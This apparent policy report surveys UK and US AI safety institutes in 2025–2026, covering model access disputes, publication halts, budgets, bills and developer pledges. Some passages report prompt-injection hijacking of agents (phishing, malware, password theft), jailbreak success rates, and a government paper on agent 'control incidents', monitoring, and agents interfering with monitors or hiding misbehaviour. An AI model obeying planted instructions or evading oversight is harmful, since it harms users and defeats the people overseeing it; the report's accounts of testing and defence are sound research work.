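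The institute's public reporting became most limited on biology. Its two posts on the subject appeared on the same day in October, and both were about controls on specialised biological tools. In one study, the institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they could, controls on access to the originals would be less effective.

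Neither was a test of a new general-purpose model. In December 2025 the institute published combined results on how much frontier models help people plan laboratory work, but none of the 2026 summaries describes an update. It may have kept testing and withheld the results, as it did in 2024. UK AISI published how well several models released in 2026 attacked a network, but not whether those models made it easier to produce a pathogen.

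## Access to new models withheld from the UK institute, autumn 2026

UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before release because OpenAI chose to provide it. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access in October, on terms neither government has published.

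### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, all of them American. About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the report and said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

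UK AISI confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a Commons committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, added that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", and gave Astra as an example.

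Anthropic said the model was only available to "a set of U.S. organizations", without explaining why. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times report, says that the company declined to comment but had earlier said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. It also quotes an unnamed British government source who feared that the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model.

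The public could use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. UK AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but it needed Mythos 5.1 or a model with its safeguards turned off to measure how capable the underlying model was in hacking or biology.

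In the Commons on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to reduce them, but he did not mention the withheld model. The Cabinet Office pointed the press to the institute's test of Astra.

### The White House request

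On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the report to cover these three models and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

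CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior US administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

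The evidence for a request is therefore fairly good, but how the companies responded is less clear. Neither has publicly confirmed withholding any of the three models launched on 22 September. The request was for a delay, not a permanent refusal, but a delay can still defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing, because evaluators who receive a model after its launch can no longer influence the version that goes on sale.

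### American policy and other explanations

American policy is the best-supported explanation. The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, and said that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, so either US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra or the policy was newer than the official implied.

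The request also fits the administration's conduct over the summer. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed. Anthropic had particular reason to comply after the suspension of Fable 5.

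It is harder to show that the same policy explains why Mythos 5.1 was withheld. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House request. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) says the same but dates the request to late September. Mythos 5.1 had been out for about three weeks by then, so Kommersant's date and its explanation cannot both be right. Washington may have made an earlier request, as some British officials suspected, but no one has confirmed it.

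None of the quoted officials mentioned UK AISI's July incident with Mythos 5, although it gave American officials a plausible reason to worry about British evaluators handling models without safeguards. OpenAI gave the institute Astra after the incident, and Anthropic's restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States, not only UK AISI.

According to Minval Politika, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, which was a bad time for another dispute with Washington. This could also have made the company more willing to comply, but there is no evidence that it did.

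### Access returns in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the British government had been working with the US government and developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the discussions had taken place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York.

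The word "retain" was diplomatic, since ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out. Narayan named only one model under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Press reports in September had said OpenAI and Anthropic were asked to withhold models, so the test of Argon did not show that either company had resumed sharing.

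According to Kommersant, The Telegraph reported that the restored access covered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By December there was public evidence of this for two of the three companies.

| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic), 1 September | No | UK AISI's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office and UK AISI |
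| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 22 September | Unclear; White House reportedly asked for a delay | Unnamed officials |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), 22 September | Unclear; White House reportedly asked for a delay | Unnamed officials |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Under test by 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), mid-November | Yes | OpenAI |

On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), told a Commons committee that the company valued its work with UK AISI on "the safety and security of our models". She did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or any later model.

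It is also unclear what Britain agreed to in return for access, if anything. American agencies may still review each model first but finish sooner. Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

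*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, and the institute may never have received access to that model.

### No right to a model

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made this point on 14 September, between the two access disputes. Its report, as summarised in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, says British regulators also cannot test AI systems before release or block any that pose unacceptable risks.

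In February 2024 the government accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The Labour government that took office that July worked on a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and put the UK safety institute at arm's length from ministers.

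The government later delayed the bill. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it planned to give the institute statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to UK Parliament. This approach does not help evaluators get a model that no one in Britain is using yet, though it suits cases such as a hospital buying diagnostic software, where a health regulator can inspect how the hospital uses it.

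Without legal powers, Britain depends on companies' voluntary promises. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs what they would do if UK AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a dangerous model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's representative said the company could pause or cancel the model's release, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Both warned that they do not always control models hosted by other companies. These assurances also offer little protection against a model that UK AISI has not received, since the institute would struggle to produce the evidence.

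Parliament has had similar trouble getting information. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White refused because the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking to see the full version in confidence.

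### A legal right of access

Byrne's committee proposed the most detailed remedy in its November report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models.

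Under its plan, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or ban a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a model would trigger a new assessment. This last rule could apply when a developer upgrades a model without changing its name, as with Mythos Preview.

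Keeping the regulator separate from the institute is sensible because UK AISI's best safeguard work depended on close cooperation from developers. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to force its engineers to be helpful. Separation would not fully protect that cooperation, because developers would know that the institute's findings could lead the regulator to block a release.

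A bigger difficulty is that the main developers are foreign. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but that would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. A broader law could require a company that sells anything in Britain to submit all its frontier models. This would give the government more leverage, but companies might launch products later in Britain or not at all.

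The US government could also forbid the transfer. A British statute would not have released Anthropic from the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the two countries' laws conflicted, a developer would probably obey the American one, because most of its offices, staff and computers are in the United States. Statutory access would therefore work best when a company is merely reluctant to share a model. It would help much less when the US government has ordered the company not to, and perhaps not much more when the government has only asked informally.

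TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* also objects that rich companies can more easily afford independent testing than smaller rivals can. A law could largely avoid this problem by covering only the most capable models, as OpenAI has proposed. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules with independent assessments, so companies may resist a British law less than they would have in 2023. But OpenAI could support American rules and still object to a foreign government's demand for an unreleased model.

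Access alone may not be enough. According to Parallel Parliament, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It isn't clear that UK AISI had tested that version of Grok or looked for this problem. But she was right that the institute could not have stopped the release whatever it found, which is why Byrne's committee wants a regulator as well as a right of access.

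### Standards, allies and more money

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check AI systems for customers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become these companies' common tool. The institute could also help set requirements for assurance in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the companies that met them. The institute could do most of this without a model from Anthropic. They also propose more research on ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to identify and trace AI agents.

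The authors acknowledge that the assurance role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. I also think that standards written without experience of the newest models could soon be out of date, because UK AISI's advice is valuable largely because it has seen those models. Standards can give the institute useful work when a developer withholds a model, but they can't replace early access.

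The institute had already started writing guidance for others. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute published a best-practice paper on 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech. Kendall also wanted to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. A developer would find it harder to ignore these countries together than Britain alone, but they could not overrule an American export restriction either.

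Burnham has sought a wider agreement. On 22 September he was in New York to meet Trump and promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. Business Standard reported that he told business leaders he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", and that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Politico story appeared two days later. Burnham plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Byrne's committee wants that agenda to include access to models, but warned the government not to delay British safeguards while waiting for an international agreement.

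On 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI. It also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI could use its extra money for harder cyber ranges and more evaluators, and a developer may be more willing to share a model with testers who find flaws the developer's own staff miss. But UK AISI was already the world's best-funded body of its kind in September, and that funding had not secured it access to Mythos 5.1.

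By late November the Prime Minister was seeing the institute's findings before publication. TRT Haber reported that Burnham had seen the Zero Energy results before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. King Charles had called an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace for Friday, 4 December. It is unclear whether the summit produced any commitment on access to models.

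## What the US center published, and its silence since August 2026

By autumn 2026 the US center had agreements with five leading American developers that covered unreleased models, but it had stopped publishing model assessments. It had taken the name CAISI in June 2025, and nearly all the assessments it published under that name were of Chinese models already on the market.

### The first report on DeepSeek

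On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists public ones including SWE-bench Verified for software engineering, several mathematics contests, and AgentDojo for resistance to hijacking.

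The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where NIST said the American model solved over 20% more tasks. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later NIST report, gives the scores. On the Cybench hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.8% and 89%. The results also depended on which American model was compared with V3.1. Opus 4 scored only 46.9% on Cybench, and gpt-oss was 12 points behind V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

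DeepSeek did much worse on security. Agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS.

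The most disputed figure was on cost. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller product than GPT-5. According to iHLS, CAISI answered that it had matched models by performance, not size. That comparison is reasonable for a customer who wants a job done cheaply, but it doesn't support a general claim that American models cost less.

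Tom's Hardware objected that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week, so some of the results might already be out of date. It also noted that CAISI had made its own censorship test because no standard one existed and that other tests might give different results.

Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The report was politically useful to both men, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

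### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI published four more assessments under that name, the last of them jointly with UK AISI.

| Model | Published | Capability | Safeguards or security | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Reported | Reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model yet, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software | Not reported | Reported |
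| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | July 2026 | Behind leading US models in hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Reported | Outside its scope |

In the Kimi K2 Thinking report, the model's censorship score depended heavily on language. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, and 7% when it was asked in English.

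CAISI used item response theory, a method developed for school and psychological testing, to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with capability θ has a probability σ(θ − δ) of solving a task of difficulty δ, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the capability and difficulty values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put them on a scale where a 400-point gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

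GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro's performance similar to that of GPT-5, then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* attributes the difference between those results and CAISI's to the choice of benchmarks. CAISI's suite included two sets of non-public tasks. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests after seeing which ones favoured the American models. But a single score doesn't show how much the gap varied by subject. V4 Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 32% against 71% in hacking. The 32% was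 an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. The administration had announced the opposite about DeepSeek seven months earlier, so the finding was awkward for it and is some evidence that CAISI was not just producing advocacy.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reported mixed results. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

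The comparison of refusals has a weakness because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. CAISI warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ. Still, anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, so an attacker would probably use the version CAISI tested.

The appendix to this report contains some of the few scores that CAISI has published for recent American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off but their refusal training still active. CAISI published their scores only for comparison with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, months after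 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out.

Later that month CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. The model completed The Last Ones, the British cyber range, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out attacks. The joint test shows that the two institutes were still working together, although NIST had not mentioned any foreign partner when it announced the May agreements.

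### Why these reports are a different kind of test

When CAISI tests an American model before release, the developer supplies access and can fix the problems evaluators find. CAISI had no such relationship with DeepSeek. It downloaded the publicly released models, after other people already had copies that DeepSeek could not recall. The report was for companies choosing a supplier and officials judging how far behind China was, so CAISI counted downloads and compared prices, which would not help decide whether an unreleased model was safe to launch.

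CAISI published these results and kept most American ones to itself because the AI Action Plan had told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", and because it had no developer's secrets to protect in those evaluations. The reports therefore don't show that CAISI had shifted its attention away from American models. Two sources familiar with its work said in summer 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

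### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the executive order on covered frontier models, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources also said White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

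Some officials saw a contest for control. They were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. According to the same report, CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

The center published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July despite the halt. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, but nobody has publicly explained why these two assessments came out. The center appears to have published no assessments since August. In late November, the GLM-5.2 report was still the news item on its page.

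The reported reason for the halt also no longer applies, at least in part. Officials asked CAISI to wait while agencies implemented the order, and the White House announced in early August that the framework was finished. A permanent halt would need a different justification, and it is hard to see one for withholding general scores of a Chinese model that anyone can test.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible".

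Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why officials had blocked the reports and removed the documents on testing agreements, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He asked for a reply by 1 September, but none appears to be public.

Khanna was right that findings on propaganda had disappeared from the reports. But the June order does not explain their disappearance, because the V4 Pro report of 1 May already had no section on political content. CAISI may have dropped the subject, or it may have been saving the results for a longer report that never came out.

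### What the center still issued

On 16 October the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review, the paper defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An attacker tricking the agent with planted instructions does not alone count as a control incident, because the paper treats the resulting actions as instructed.

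The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their setup. Developers should monitor an agent's reasoning and actions, keep it from interfering with the monitors, and be able to shut it down quickly. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the original incident. If the incident happened during training, they should also avoid teaching the model to hide such behaviour better. In the paper, the agencies also ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the center and the NSA.

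This is the clearest American work on loss-of-control risk since the 2025 renaming, though the center that published it lists its priorities as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It gives developers guidance on handling misbehaviour but contains no findings on how often particular models misbehave.

### Three leaders and a third name

The center lost two directors during these changes. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios but gave no reason.

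Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The Commerce Department said Fall had resigned, and it is unclear which account is right.

Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST only since June, became the center's acting director while keeping his NIST job. Quartz (2026) reported that the department promised a new director within weeks. By 8 November, the center still had no permanent director.

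The center's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), appeared that autumn. Khanna still called it CAISI when he wrote to Lutnick in mid-August, and press reports used the new name by 12 October. No exact date or official reason for the change appears to be public. The most likely explanation is that Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center too.

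The center's tasks barely changed when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center uses "super intelligence" for ordinary commercial models, although the term literally means systems far beyond human ability.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed the report, which cited a White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

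The Associated Press gave a somewhat different account on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* does not name the office, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine than a formal transfer because it may produce no order or organisation chart.

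Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, which pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

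Others argued that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. There is a case for this, since independence does little good if nobody consults the center. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal role in the June decisions to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall was briefed on the technical findings, but the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among Trump's advisers and business leaders.

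But officials close to the president could listen to the evaluators without supervising them. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding. The strongest reason for concern is that it had already stopped the center from publishing while the staff still answered to Commerce. Unless the center publishes its results, outsiders can't compare them with later decisions, so they can't tell whether the new arrangement has given the evaluators more influence or less.

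### Budget and staff compared with Britain

The AP puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By Transformer's figures, UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Both outlets' funding comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The extra £120 million that Britain announced in October should widen the gap.

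The difference may show in the results. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Developers choose what system cards include, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Its staff are well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. But CAISI's team is small and also has to assess Chinese models, write standards and advise other agencies, which leaves less time to spend months attacking one developer's safeguards.

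### Bills to give the center a legal basis

No law defines the center's duties or protects it from closure. The bill that would most directly change this is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June. It would write the center's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. It would also require a study of whether the center should leave NIST.

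A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Most Democrats disliked a provision overriding state AI laws, and Transformer reported that this left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

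None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again. Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The reported changes cover state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but not the center's status.

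Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which Khanna could not do as a member of the minority. They may learn why the reports stopped before Congress can pass a law, because a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Writing the center into law would make it harder to close, but would not necessarily have prevented the June order. To prevent an order like that, Congress would probably have to require publication as well.

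## What developers have promised about outside testing

Besides signing agreements with the two institutes, developers have made joint pledges to governments, published their own safety frameworks and, since September 2026, agreed to hire outside auditors. The joint pledges mention external testing but largely let companies choose the testers. Neither those pledges nor Anthropic's current framework makes a release depend on the result of a government test.

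### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised "internal and external red-teaming" of new models, drawing on "independent domain experts". A company could meet that promise by hiring its own consultants. The companies also promised to share information with governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not promise to give any government a model to test.

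The subjects were biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, models' ability to copy themselves, and bias and discrimination, a wider range than in the institutes' joint tests a year later. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial tests.

These promises applied only to models "overall more powerful" than anything already released. So OpenAI did not clearly break its word in 2025 when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" and published no safety report. The limit also excludes a cheaper model that only equals the market leader at hacking, although an attacker might well prefer the cheaper one.

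The White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the commitments should still apply. A company could argue that newer state laws have replaced parts of them.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among them. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This commitment went further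 than the 2023 pledge because it put a condition on release.

However, each company decides for itself whether a model meets the condition. The companies also agreed to involve their home governments, external evaluators and others earlier in the process, when setting the thresholds for unacceptable risk. For most of them, the home government is the American one, so Britain gained little claim on American models even though it co-hosted the pledge. The passages at issue in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute were weaker still, since a company could meet its commitment on government involvement by stating that no government had been involved.

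### Anthropic's framework from 2023 to 2026

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which it has since revised (Anthropic, 2026).

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the idea of required safeguards. Anthropic also promised in the policy to publish key materials and "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains".

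Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He added that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. That is true, but it also means the earlier pledge to pause was weaker than it sounded.

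Anthropic still promises to delay models in some cases. For instance, it will delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It considers a model "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

The rewrite is more specific about outside scrutiny. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, provides for external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the dangers from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the process:

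1. Staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it and decide whether any deployment or development plans go ahead.
3. They share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps to choose directors.
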